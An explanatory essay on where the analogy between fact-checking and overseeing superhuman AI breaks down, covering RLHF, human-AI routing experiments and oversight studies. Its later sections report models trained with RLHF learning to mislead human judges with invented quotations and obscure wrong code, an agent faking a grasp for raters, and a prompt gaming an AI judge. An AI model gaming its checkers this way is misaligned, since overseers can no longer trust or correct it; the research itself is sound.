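# Where the fact-checking analogy for overseeing superhuman AI breaks down

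## What fact-checkers do, what AI overseers do, and why the two are compared

Fact-checkers establish whether published claims are true. They trace each claim to its sources, consult people who know the subject and publish a verdict with reasons. The practice comes from journalism and has become a distinct occupation over the past twenty years. *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025) reports 439 independent fact-checking projects in 111 countries as of May 2024.

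Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that looks for ways people can correctly judge an AI system's outputs even when the system is more knowledgeable or capable than they are. Researchers need test tasks on which human judgement already fails fairly often, and some have chosen fact-checking. This resembles overseeing AI in that a person with limited time and knowledge must decide whether to believe a statement. How similar the two are beyond that depends on the details of how each is done.

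### A political claim

On February 3, 2026, Donald Trump said in the Oval Office, "The crime rate now is the lowest it's been since 1900." The American fact-checker PolitiFact published its check nine days later. Jacobson (2026), in *Is Donald Trump right that the U.S. crime rate is at its lowest…?*, counted at least ten versions of the statement between January 29 and February 8.

Repetition of that kind is one reason to pick a claim. *Fact-check?* (2026), reviewing earlier research, lists virality among the prerequisites, along with checkability and the available evidence and resources. Fact-checkers also pick claims that they already suspect. Staff at FactCheck.org, another American organisation, search transcripts of talk shows, speeches and campaign advertisements for statements that may be wrong or misleading, and drop a claim if the speaker's evidence holds up (*Our Process*, 2025).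 Published fact-checks therefore lean heavily towards false claims. *Fact-check?* reports that only 8.0% of verdicts were "true" or "mostly true" in a collection of 118,112 claims checked by 39 organisations between 1995 and 2025. British fact-checkers work in much the same way, and *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) warns that their findings are a poor guide to wider trends because they do not check a random sample of public claims.

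The next step is to ask the speaker. *PolitiFact's checklist for thorough fact-checking* (Holan, 2022) puts this first because people seldom invent a claim from nothing, and the burden of proof rests with whoever made the statement. The White House replied with an Axios article, *U.S. murder rate hits lowest level since 1900, report says* (2026). The reply narrowed the claim from crime to murder. The FBI's definition of crime also covers rape, robbery, assault, burglary, theft, car theft and arson.

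Fact-checkers look beyond news articles to the sources behind them. The ten professionals whom Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted court documents, official statements and raw data, and one avoided news reports altogether because journalists add their own interpretation. Jacobson went on to the article's source, *Crime Trends in U.S. Cities* (2026), by the Council on Criminal Justice, an independent research group. The council had found 21% fewer homicides in 2025 than in 2024 across 35 cities. From this it projected a "strong possibility" that the national rate would fall to about 4.0 per 100,000 residents once the FBI had nationwide figures, which would be the lowest in records going back to 1900. The claim lost its qualifications as it was repeated. The council made a projection about homicide. Axios presented the result as fact in its headline, credited it to a report, and used the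 word "likely" only in the text. The president dropped both "likely" and the restriction to murder.

Jacobson then wrote to two experts. Ernesto Lopez of the council said his group had looked only at murder and non-negligent manslaughter for the 125-year comparison. Jeff Asher, a crime data researcher with his own projection (about 4.2 per 100,000), raised a problem with the comparison. The FBI has used its present method only since 1960. Its figures for 1930 to 1959 cover a smaller share of the population and use different definitions, and the only numbers from before 1930 come from public health records, which also count killings that the law considers justifiable. Asher thought nobody could say for sure whether 2025 was a record low, while Lopez had a "high degree of confidence" that it could prove to be one. Holan advises fact-checkers to ask an expert whether anyone they respect might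 disagree, and here the two experts did disagree, though only about the older data.

PolitiFact's verdict was Half True, which WRAL's *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings* defines as partially accurate but omitting important details or taking things out of context. Fact-checkers usually reach such verdicts collectively. One Polish fact-checker told Warren and colleagues that everybody on his team has to agree before an article goes out, and at FactCheck.org four people who took no part in the reporting normally review each story. Some interviewees also distrusted one-word ratings because they thought most misleading claims contain some truth, and preferred to explain in a sentence which part is wrong.

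The published check ends with a list of sources, including the dates of the emails to Lopez and Asher, so that readers can repeat the work. A fact-checker interviewed for *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025) demanded that everything be verifiable from the listed sources, and some of Warren's interviewees avoid paid software so that readers can use the same tools. PolitiFact corrected this check on the day it appeared, because it had given the wrong percentage for the fall in the murder rate. The check is now listed on the page *Corrections and Updates*, whose scorecard adds up to 705 rated items. That total covers the mistakes and changes that somebody noticed, with no estimate of how many were missed. PolitiFact expected the FBI's final figures for 2025 later in 2026, and these would further test the experts' projections.

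### An AI answer

Overseers of AI systems also rate statements, but they usually use the ratings for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people score highly. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) gives "Why are some lakes green?" as representative of what people ask Google's chatbot. Suppose a developer includes this question in a round of RLHF.

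The model first produces several answers to the same question, which differ because it draws each word or word fragment from a set of probabilities. Say answer A explains that phosphorus and nitrogen feed algae, while answer B, which is longer and reads better, attributes the colour mostly to copper in the rocks. A paid rater sees the two side by side and marks the better one. The rater may look the matter up or go by how the answers read.

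One such choice teaches little, so the developer collects many thousands and uses them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters will prefer. The reward model gives every answer a number *r*. In the standard formulation, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, raters are predicted to prefer each one 50% of the time, and if one leads by a point, they are predicted to prefer it about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' choices. After training, the reward model can score answers that no person has read.

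In the last step, the original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the original model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model from moving too far from its starting point. If raters prefer answers like B often enough, the trained model will produce more of them, whether or not copper is involved. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, trains directly on the raters' choices without a separate reward model, but it depends on the raters just as much.

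A reward model can also be used without any training update. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checking assistant, ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded the runs with faulty formatting and took the most common verdict. Of the runs that reached this verdict, they showed human raters only the one that the reward model scored highest.

### Judging a system that knows more than its judges

RLHF depends on how well its human raters can judge answers. Jain and colleagues point out that when raters cannot tell a good answer from one that merely looks good, their feedback may reward misleading or flattering output. In her talk *Scalable Oversight*, Sophie Bridgers, a cognitive scientist at Google DeepMind, says that ordinary alignment work assumes people can more or less evaluate what a model does, whereas scalable oversight prepares for models that are more expert than their supervisors.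 DeepMind now prefers the term "amplified oversight", because "scalable" could also mean checking a very large number of outputs.

Most of the proposals use AI to help with the judging. An AI critic may point out flaws in an answer. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. Bridgers works on rater assistance, in which a person makes the decision but can draw on an AI system's research. The results can be used to train a model, as in RLHF, to test a finished one, or to monitor one in use.

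To test whether any of this helps, an experimenter needs gold labels, which are the answers that the experiment treats as true and scores the checker against. Jain and colleagues used a test set of 1,918 sentences, all from real responses by Google's chatbot. Three people with special training in verifying facts rated each sentence, and the majority rating became the gold label. The researchers checked some of the labels by hand and found them very accurate. Still, these labels are careful human judgements, and if two of the three raters make the same error, the experiment treats that error as true.

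With gold labels, one can compute the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that a checker accepts as correct. (Some work on misinformation instead uses the term for true statements that a checker wrongly flags.) Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a checker accepts all 900 correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is 98%, but its false positive rate is 20%. The false positive rate is the figure that matters for safety, and it is harder to obtain than accuracy because somebody has to know which 100 answers were wrong.

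This is why researchers use an experiment they call a sandwich. They choose a task that an AI system does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. One group of non-experts does the task alone, another does it with the AI system's help, and the researchers grade both groups against the experts' answers. The non-experts represent people in a future where the AI system is more capable than everyone. They may not consult the experts, because nobody in that future could provide the correct answers. In Bridgers' version, the non-experts are human raters, the AI system is a fact-checking assistant, and the experts are professional fact-checkers. The aim is for raters using the assistant to match the experts. In the experiments her team later published, some forms of help made raters more accurate, while others led them to follow the assistant's mistakes.

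The design needs an upper layer. Jain and colleagues expect gold labels from experts to become harder to collect as AI systems improve, and they suspect there may already be no good way to get them for some subjects, such as moral reasoning.

### Who draws the comparison, and what they claim

Bridgers gave three reasons for working on factuality. False statements by AI systems are a safety problem today. Checking them is already hard for people, so there is room to show that an assistant helps. Although fact-checking is "nuanced and complicated", its ground truth is "arguably more objective" than a judgement about which answer is nicer or better written, so a team can tell whether a change in method has helped. Jain and colleagues repeat the first two reasons in print.

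The third reason is the weakest when set against what fact-checkers do. PolitiFact has six ratings and attaches an article to each. The DeepMind team used only "accurate" and "inaccurate", and when scoring its human raters it counted "disputed" and "unsupported" as inaccurate. Trump's sentence about crime would most likely have been scored inaccurate, and the score would have left out the record low in murders since 1960 that both experts expected. This simplification is reasonable for an experiment, which needs a score, but it makes the laboratory task much narrower than professional fact-checking.

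People who work on fact-checking have also made the comparison. In Community Notes, users of the social network X write corrective notes on posts and rate one another's notes. X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), several of whom work on Community Notes at X, propose in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that AI systems should write notes too, while only people rate them. They worry that raters may reward a note for its polish. One remedy they consider is to have one AI system attack a note, checking its sources and looking for counter-evidence, while another defends it and the rater decides between them. They point out that AI safety researchers call this approach scalable oversight.

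None of these researchers claims that fact-checking and overseeing a highly capable AI system are the same activity. DeepMind uses fact-checking to test oversight methods while experts can still check the results. Li and colleagues borrow a method from oversight research because it may help their raters. None of them sets out what fact-checking depends on, but the crime rate example suggests four conditions. These conditions usually hold in fact-checking, although Warren's interviewees often could not get the information they needed. Each has a counterpart in AI oversight that may fail.

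1. Nobody trains the claimant on the verdicts. A rating of Half True may embarrass a president, but no procedure adjusts him until his statements score well. RLHF adjusts a model in just this way.

2. Missed errors tend to surface. Readers write in, other organisations check the same speech, and official figures come out later. An AI developer may have no means of learning how many wrong outputs its checkers accepted.

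3. Outside experts exist. Asher worked for neither the White House nor the Council on Criminal Justice, and he knew the data well enough to question both. With some AI outputs, the only people able to judge may be the developer's own staff, or there may be nobody.

4. The checker can follow the evidence. The difference between murder and crime, and the break in the FBI's figures at 1960, are things a journalist can grasp once an expert has pointed them out. An AI system's reasons may lie beyond its checker, and the distance can grow as the systems improve.

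## Two experiments in which people fact-check AI answers

The comparison between fact-checking and AI oversight looks best where all four of those conditions hold, as they largely did in the experiments that Jain and colleagues posted on 30 October 2025. The participants were paid crowdworkers recruited through the website Prolific, not professional fact-checkers. The team had screened them for general competence but not for skill at verifying facts. Together, the participants and an AI system gave better verdicts than either gave alone. A later wave of the same study and an experiment by another group make it less clear how widely that result applies.

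### Sending the doubtful cases to people

The 1,918 sentences date from late 2023 and early 2024. To build an AI rater, Jain and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, on step-by-step fact-checks written by skilled human raters.

The AI rater follows the same steps. It first splits a sentence into separate factual claims. For example, a sentence saying that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C becomes two claims, that strawberries contain vitamin C and that the amount is a significant part of the recommended daily intake. The rater searches the web for evidence on each claim, getting about five results per query, until it has enough to decide. It copies the most relevant passages word for word, with their web addresses. It then writes a short explanation of whether each claim is right, citing the passages, and gives each claim a verdict. The sentence passes only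 if every claim passes.

On average, about 33 of the 50 runs on each sentence had the correct format. The AI's rating was the most common verdict among these runs, and its confidence was the share of them that gave that verdict. If 20 runs rated a sentence accurate and 13 rated it inaccurate, the rating was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61. Because there were only two possible verdicts, confidence could not fall below 0.5. The AI was right more often when its confidence was higher, so confidence was a fairly good guide to whether a rating was correct.

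Across the whole set, the AI's ratings matched the gold labels 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for the 475 people who rated the sentences without help. Each sentence had 5.5 usable ratings on average, so the team also took a majority vote, which cancels some individual mistakes. This raised the human score to 80.6% (an appendix gives 84.7%), still below the AI's.

People were nevertheless better on the sentences where the AI was unsure. The team therefore tried a simple routing rule: accept the AI's rating if its confidence is above 0.62, and otherwise use the majority vote of the human raters. The rule sent 280 sentences to people, about 15% of the total. On those sentences the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. The gain for the whole set is the share of sentences sent to people multiplied by their advantage on them:

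(280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

That is about 30 sentences, and it accounts for the rise from 87.7% to 89.3%. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.012, so if there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 80 tries).

By the same figures, the AI got about 236 sentences wrong, and some 111 of these were among the 280 that went to people. The AI was confident but wrong on the other 125 or so. Better human raters can't reduce that number, because the routing rule doesn't send those sentences to anyone. Readers also can't tell from the published scores how many of the errors were false sentences that passed, because the team reports accuracy but not the false positive rate.

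Another reason for caution about the 0.62 threshold is that the researchers chose it after seeing which thresholds gave the best results on these same sentences, and they had no separate set to test it on. They count this as a key limitation. The gain does not seem to depend on that exact threshold, since a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, but its size is probably slightly overstated.

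### What to show the rater

The team next asked whether the AI could help people with the sentences it had handed over. On these sentences, the AI was wrong more often than people were. The researchers split Prolific workers into ten groups of about 72. One group worked unaided. The others saw some or all of the AI's output, ranging from search results alone to the full report with explanations, verdicts and a confidence score. A box around this material warned that it could be misleading.

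The table shows individual raters' average accuracy on the 280 sentences, overall and by whether the AI's verdict was right. These scores are lower than the majority-vote scores above because they are for individuals. The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.

| What raters saw | All 280 | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | no significant change | no significant change |
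| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two reports arguing opposite verdicts | 64.9% | no significant change | no significant change |

The fourth row shows over-reliance most clearly. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning together with its verdicts did very well when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they did much worse than people with no help, and worse than chance. The two effects roughly cancelled, so the overall score showed only a small improvement. Adding the confidence score to this display did not prevent the harm. A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also misled raters, though less strongly.

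Search results with quoted evidence were the only display that helped when the AI was right without hurting when it was wrong. Raters saw what the AI had found but had to reach the verdict themselves. The researchers point out that the evidence may often have been sound even where the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. If so, their measure of over-reliance, which depends only on the final verdict, does not quite capture whether what raters saw was misleading.

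The last row is a simplified version of AI debate. Raters who saw both reports did no better when the AI's preferred verdict was right and no worse when it was wrong. The researchers suspect that many of them ignored the material, which had twice as much text as the next longest display. The team had also not trained the model to argue both sides.

Bonuses for accuracy did not stop over-reliance either. In further experiments, the team offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they reached 80% accuracy. Unaided raters were somewhat more accurate on the sentences that the AI got wrong (67.1% with the bonus, 61.4% without), which suggests that they tried harder. Raters who saw the AI's full reasoning and verdicts still followed its mistakes.

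The finding about evidence had a p-value of 0.023 against the unaided group. Because the researchers compared nine kinds of help with that group, a strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.006, which this finding does not meet. Some support comes from *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), in which 208 crowdworkers decided whether to use an AI system's verdict on a claim or do more research. The claims came from professional fact-checking sites, and participants could open two evidence documents beside each verdict. In every condition they named the evidence as the most useful thing on the screen, but they used it less when the screen also showed a written explanation. In an early trial that asked only whether the claim was true, people read the evidence and largely ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question. These results fit the idea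 that an explanation draws readers away from the sources, though they concern what people consult, not whether they end up right.

To see what evidence could add to the routing rule, Jain and colleagues repeated that condition with 264 participants and enough ratings per sentence for a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, up from 71.3% for the earlier unaided raters, or about 37 more correct verdicts. This raised the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%, the study's best result, ahead of the AI alone, people alone, and routing without assistance. About three quarters of the roughly 167 remaining errors were mistakes the AI had made with high confidence.

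### The same raters, later

The 91.3% reflects both evidence and practice. The team had opened the repeat experiment to everyone who had taken part before, so the raters who saw the evidence also had more practice than the unaided raters to whom the team compared them. A third wave of experiments let the team examine the two effects separately. It drew on the same pool of workers, who by then had more experience, partly from fact-checking tasks for other Google teams. About 470 people took part in each of four conditions, and each group collectively rated all 1,918 sentences.

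Unaided individuals now scored 82.7%, up from 75.1% in the first wave. Routing still improved accuracy, reaching 90.3% with a majority vote of unaided raters, compared with the AI's unchanged 87.7%. The evidence display no longer made a significant difference, and routing with it reached 90.5%. On the 280 difficult sentences, the complete report, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered individual accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

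So most of the advantage that the evidence display seemed to give in the earlier comparison may have come from practice. The team concludes more broadly that the right form of help changes with the people who receive it, and that developers will need to keep adjusting it. This is worrying for oversight because the team found the change only by comparing the results with the gold labels again. The AI rater and the sentences had not changed, and the display that did harm had earlier looked neutral overall.

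Rishub Jain, who co-led the study, has since worked on two follow-ups that take the method beyond fact-checking, with much weaker results so far. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) used GPT-5-mini on questions that covered factual knowledge, long documents and deception. Routing scored 69.3%, against 68.9% for the AI alone. Routing depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong, but GPT-5-mini's stated confidence was about the same whether it was right or wrong. On one set of short factual questions, the AI scored 98.3% and the human majority 81.7%. The researchers left that set out of the routing test because it gave people almost nothing to correct.

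Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested 416 raters on 3,957 items. On 12.7% of the items, small panels of unaided people were right and the AI, a Claude Sonnet model, was wrong, so a perfect rule for routing each item to the people or the AI would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. But across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and raters, the best routing rule for each scored on average 0.3 points below whichever of the two sources was better alone. Panels without help gave the right answer on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, while panels that saw three candidate answers with reasons did so on 20.6%. On one factual dataset the same kind of help lowered accuracy by 26.3 points, probably in part because the assistant in this study, unlike the DeepMind one, could not search the web.

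Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between assisted and unassisted raters do not isolate the effect of the help. Still, the DeepMind team saw the same pattern in the displays that steered raters most strongly toward an answer. The favourable result seems to have depended on a confidence score that tracked the AI's errors and on an assistant that fetched sources, and a more capable model does not automatically come with either.

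### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

In the DeepMind experiments, people spent at most a few minutes on a typical sentence. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people more time and let them research more freely, but found that this did not protect them from the AI's mistakes.

Their main experiment had 106 participants, all English-speaking freelancers in the United Kingdom hired through the website Upwork. Each answered 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language with strict grammatical rules. The researchers chose subjects their participants would know little about, and reworded existing questions so that nobody could find the answer by pasting the text into a search engine. Experts had verified the correct answers.

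For each question, participants first moved a slider to show how likely each answer seemed. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, with its reasoning. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, and participants knew only that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They moved the slider again, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI, and then gave a final probability. Half the participants, the intervention group, also received six follow-up questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a Lojban sentence about crying at a funeral, for instance, GPT-4 suggested looking up the exact meanings of the two verbs that distinguished the options.

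The follow-up questions did not help. Participants who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not, a difference well within chance. In the first of two recruitment waves, those who received the questions did slightly but significantly worse (72% against 74%). The gap disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers paid $15 for each correct answer and relaxed the instructions about time. The experiment was large enough to detect an improvement of about four questions in 48, so it could have missed a smaller one. Neither group did better than the 75% that someone would have scored by accepting GPT-4's answer every time.

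Another ten people, who were not part of the randomised comparison, answered the questions with web search alone and averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while another two scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to prove anything, but its results raise the possibility that the AI's answer hindered some people.

The more troubling result is that researching GPT-4's answers made participants more confident in them, on average, even when the answers were wrong. They had already become more confident when they first read the answers. Research raised their confidence less for wrong answers than for right ones, so it was of some use. One participant, who found nothing disputing a wrong answer about a medical condition, wrote: "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

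Some of this is reasonable. Suppose a person begins 75% sure of the AI's answer, and suppose that 20 minutes of research exposes a wrong answer 40% of the time and never casts doubt on a right one. If the research turns up nothing, the person should become more confident:

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6) ≈ 83%

When the flaw in a wrong answer stays hidden, this person becomes more confident in the answer without making any error in reasoning. But the flaws in the other 40% of wrong answers are exposed, and confidence in those answers drops to zero. Averaged over all the wrong answers, this person's confidence falls from 75% to 50%, whereas the confidence of Recchia and colleagues' participants rose.

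The researchers attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes. People who overestimate their own research would behave similarly. A layperson who reads about surgery for 20 minutes and finds no contradiction may take that as strong evidence when it is very weak. The experiment cannot fully separate these explanations, because everyone in the two randomised groups saw GPT-4's answer before starting to search. There is some evidence that searching well was hard. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggested follow-up questions would be likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

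Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the transcripts of an influential 2022 experiment, in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues had found that people who could chat with a language model beat both the model and people alone on difficult questions. On the questions that tested factual knowledge, people who talked to the model less did better, and those who did not talk to it at all did best. This suggests that participants answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Because people and models can answer different questions, this strategy is enough to beat either alone. But it doesn't require people to catch the model's errors, and it stops helping once the model can answer everything its users can. Confidence-based routing relies on a similar difference between people and models, so the human raters' advantage on those 280 sentences would shrink in the same way.

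In *Confirmation Bias*, the peer-reviewed version of their paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) write that their null results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly". They tested only simple kinds of help on two-option questions, and expert judges or a stronger method might do better. A smaller preliminary experiment gives one reason to think so. In it, 192 Prolific workers questioned an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5. Those who had first read arguments for both answers were no more accurate overall, but they did better on the questions that the model got wrong.

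The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The DeepMind raters did best when they couldn't see the AI's verdict, whereas Recchia and colleagues' participants always saw a verdict, with an argument for it, before they began. The material also differed. Anyone can understand a web page on whether phosphorus feeds algae, but knowing whether an exception to the hearsay rule applies takes training that 20 minutes of reading won't supply. The experiments suggest that people can catch an AI system's mistakes when the evidence is short and readable and they have not yet been told the answer. A highly capable system would often leave its checkers without short, readable evidence.

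### What both experiments could rely on

Almost every result above depends on both teams having known the right answers. The threshold of 0.62 came from comparing the AI's ratings with gold labels. Finding that a display with verdicts made raters worse on one set of sentences and better on another required knowing which sentences belonged in which set. Without an answer key, a researcher who saw participants become more confident after 20 minutes of diligent work might well have concluded that the checking had succeeded.

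The second support was public sources that the AI had not written. The DeepMind rater had to quote its passages word for word from web pages, and people could follow the links and read the surrounding text. The freelancers could consult legal and medical sites, though they didn't always have the training to use them. When an AI system produces a new scientific result or reports on its own reasoning, there may be no independent sources for a checker to look up or for a display of evidence to quote.

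Finally, neither team was training an AI on its participants' verdicts. The chatbot's sentences and GPT-4's answers were already written, so the verdicts could not change them. The DeepMind team chose which report to display using a reward model trained on the preferences of other, more skilled raters, but it did not then adjust the AI rater to make the Prolific workers agree with it. The participants therefore saw whatever errors the systems happened to make, whereas the errors that remain in RLHF are disproportionately the ones that raters have failed to notice.

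## Training against the checker: a disputed experiment and a withdrawn ChatGPT update

A short calculation shows why training leaves behind the errors that raters miss. Suppose that half of a model's errors are obvious and half are subtle, and that a checker catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. The checker catches 50% of all errors. Now suppose that training makes the model repeat the kinds of error the checker approved and drop the kinds it rejected. Of every 100 errors, 5 obvious ones and 45 subtle ones got through, so the next batch of errors is 10% obvious and 90% subtle. The same checker, working just as hard, now catches

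(0.10 × 0.90) + (0.90 × 0.10) = 18%

After another round the figure is about 11%, and it levels off at 10%, the rate for subtle errors alone. Nobody in this example tries to fool the checker. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that training can exploit a checker's weakness without any representation of that weakness, because favouring high-scoring outputs is enough.

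Whether this does harm depends on what replaces the rejected answers. Suppose 1,000 answers contain 200 errors, half of each kind, so the checker misses 100 errors at the start. If training turns every rejected error into a correct answer, the next batch contains 100 errors and the checker misses 82. The model has improved, even though the catch rate has dropped to 18%. If the model still gets 200 answers wrong, but with the new mix of errors, the checker misses 164, up from 100. Both cases look like progress if judged by rejections, which fall from 100 to 18 in the first case and to 36 in the second.

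Training against an imperfect checker therefore doesn't necessarily make a model worse. Wahi gives the example of a checker that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so training against it does no damage. Problems arise when the checker's mistakes favour some answers over others. In a production system that Wahi describes, an automatic revision of a prompt raised an AI judge's pass rate on one measure from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

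Human checkers can be fooled in the same way. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a 2017 project in which human raters compared pairs of video clips and picked the one closer to the goal. An agent that was supposed to grasp an object learned to look as if it was grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped the raters judge depth. A misleading argument about a long document is a harder problem, because no visual cue will show a rater where the argument goes wrong.

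### An experiment with human judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, released in 2024 and published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, Wen, Zhong and colleagues set out to measure how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects people who judge language models. The paper distinguishes three kinds of reward. The true reward is whether an answer is correct, as determined by careful judges with no time limit or by a full set of software tests. The human reward is the verdict of a person with limited time. The training reward is an automatic stand-in for the human reward, such as a reward model. Wen and colleagues suspected that a model trained on the stand-in would learn tricks that also fool people.

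They used two tasks, reading comprehension and programming. The reading questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The team reduced each question to two options, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program for a problem from the APPS benchmark. The program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

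For the reading task, the team tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments about such questions, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so the team based the reward on how its judges worked in a pilot study. The judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. The correlation between this reward and the human judgements was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between the judges themselves.

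Thirty-five English speakers hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Before the main study, the team dropped people who judged poorly, carelessly or with help from ChatGPT. The remaining judges earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

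| | Reading, reward model for the task | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The model's correctness barely changed in any of the three. The false positive rate rose by 24.1 points on reading with the task's own reward model and by 18.3 points on programming. The team calculated this rate only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the rise. Judges caught 59% of the wrong reading answers before training and about 35% afterwards.

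Between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the setting, made more mistakes with the trained model. The judges tried just as hard with it. The reading judges used their full three minutes with both models, and the programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

The judges' comments suggest that wrong answers were often easier to spot before training because they argued for one option and then the other. After training, the arguments were consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. In one answer, the model supported a wrong claim about open-access journals with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the judge cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Wrong programs became harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests. One such program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8%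 of the benchmark's tests. Before training, the model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the judge's first test.

Wen and colleagues also trained the model on the true reward and had people judge 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the stand-in rewards. People judging the reading answers often chose "unsure" because the model had learned to pick the right option without learning to argue for it. The team concluded that the model had learned to exploit its judges because the training reward was flawed.

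### What the reward model did not receive

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll started from the same code because they wanted to extend the work to AI judges. They reproduced the pattern on the reading task, with the reward model's scores rising while accuracy fell slightly. They then noticed that about 98% of a trained model's answers in a run were the same letter, either "A" or "B". The starting model that Wen and colleagues had published already answered "B" 88.5% of the time. They published their findings in December 2025, and ICLR's 2026 blog track carried them as *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*.

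Chandna and colleagues found two faults in the reading setup. First, the reward model received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the passage, so it could only judge whether an argument was true by how it sounded. Wen and colleagues' own appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the passage. Second, the code cut each passage given to the trained model to about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, check whether the shortened passages still held enough information to settle the question, and it rated 86% to 88% of them insufficient.

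A model in this position usually lacks the means to find the right answer, so it can raise its score only by arguing more convincingly for a guess. In the calculation above, no correct answers were available to replace the rejected errors, so only more convincing errors could replace them. The improvement under the true reward could not have exposed the first fault, because that reward came from the answer key and required no passage.

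Chandna and colleagues then re-ran the reading experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and told the model to reason before answering. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to about 50%. The reward model's scores rose along with accuracy, and the reward hacking disappeared.

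In a further run, the researchers restored the shortened passages but kept the newer model and the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the full passage accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. But the reward hacking did not come back, and they did not have the computing budget to test whether the new model or the new instructions had removed it. They also counted a run as reward hacking only if accuracy fell while reward rose. That definition excludes a model whose arguments grow more convincing while its accuracy stays at chance, which is close to what Wen and colleagues reported.

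The researchers who re-examined the experiment acknowledge several limits. They did not repeat the human study, so nobody has measured whether people would find the corrected model's wrong answers more convincing. They re-ran only one of the three settings. On programming, they found that the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and capped programs at 384 tokens. This may have encouraged dense code, but they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect there. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they argue that this experiment shows little about how often models trained with standard RLHF act on that incentive.

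Chandna and colleagues printed a reply from Wen and colleagues with the December version. In it, Wen and colleagues say they deliberately used flawed rewards to imitate flawed supervision. They argue that real judges cannot read a long article for every answer, and that earlier oversight experiments also withheld the text from the judge. They add that many companies without the largest budgets shorten texts in the same way, and that the team never instructed or explicitly rewarded the model to deceive people. Chandna and colleagues had already answered part of this by pointing out that judges in the earlier experiments could rely on a tool that verified quotations, or on a second AI system arguing the other side, while the reward model here had no such help.

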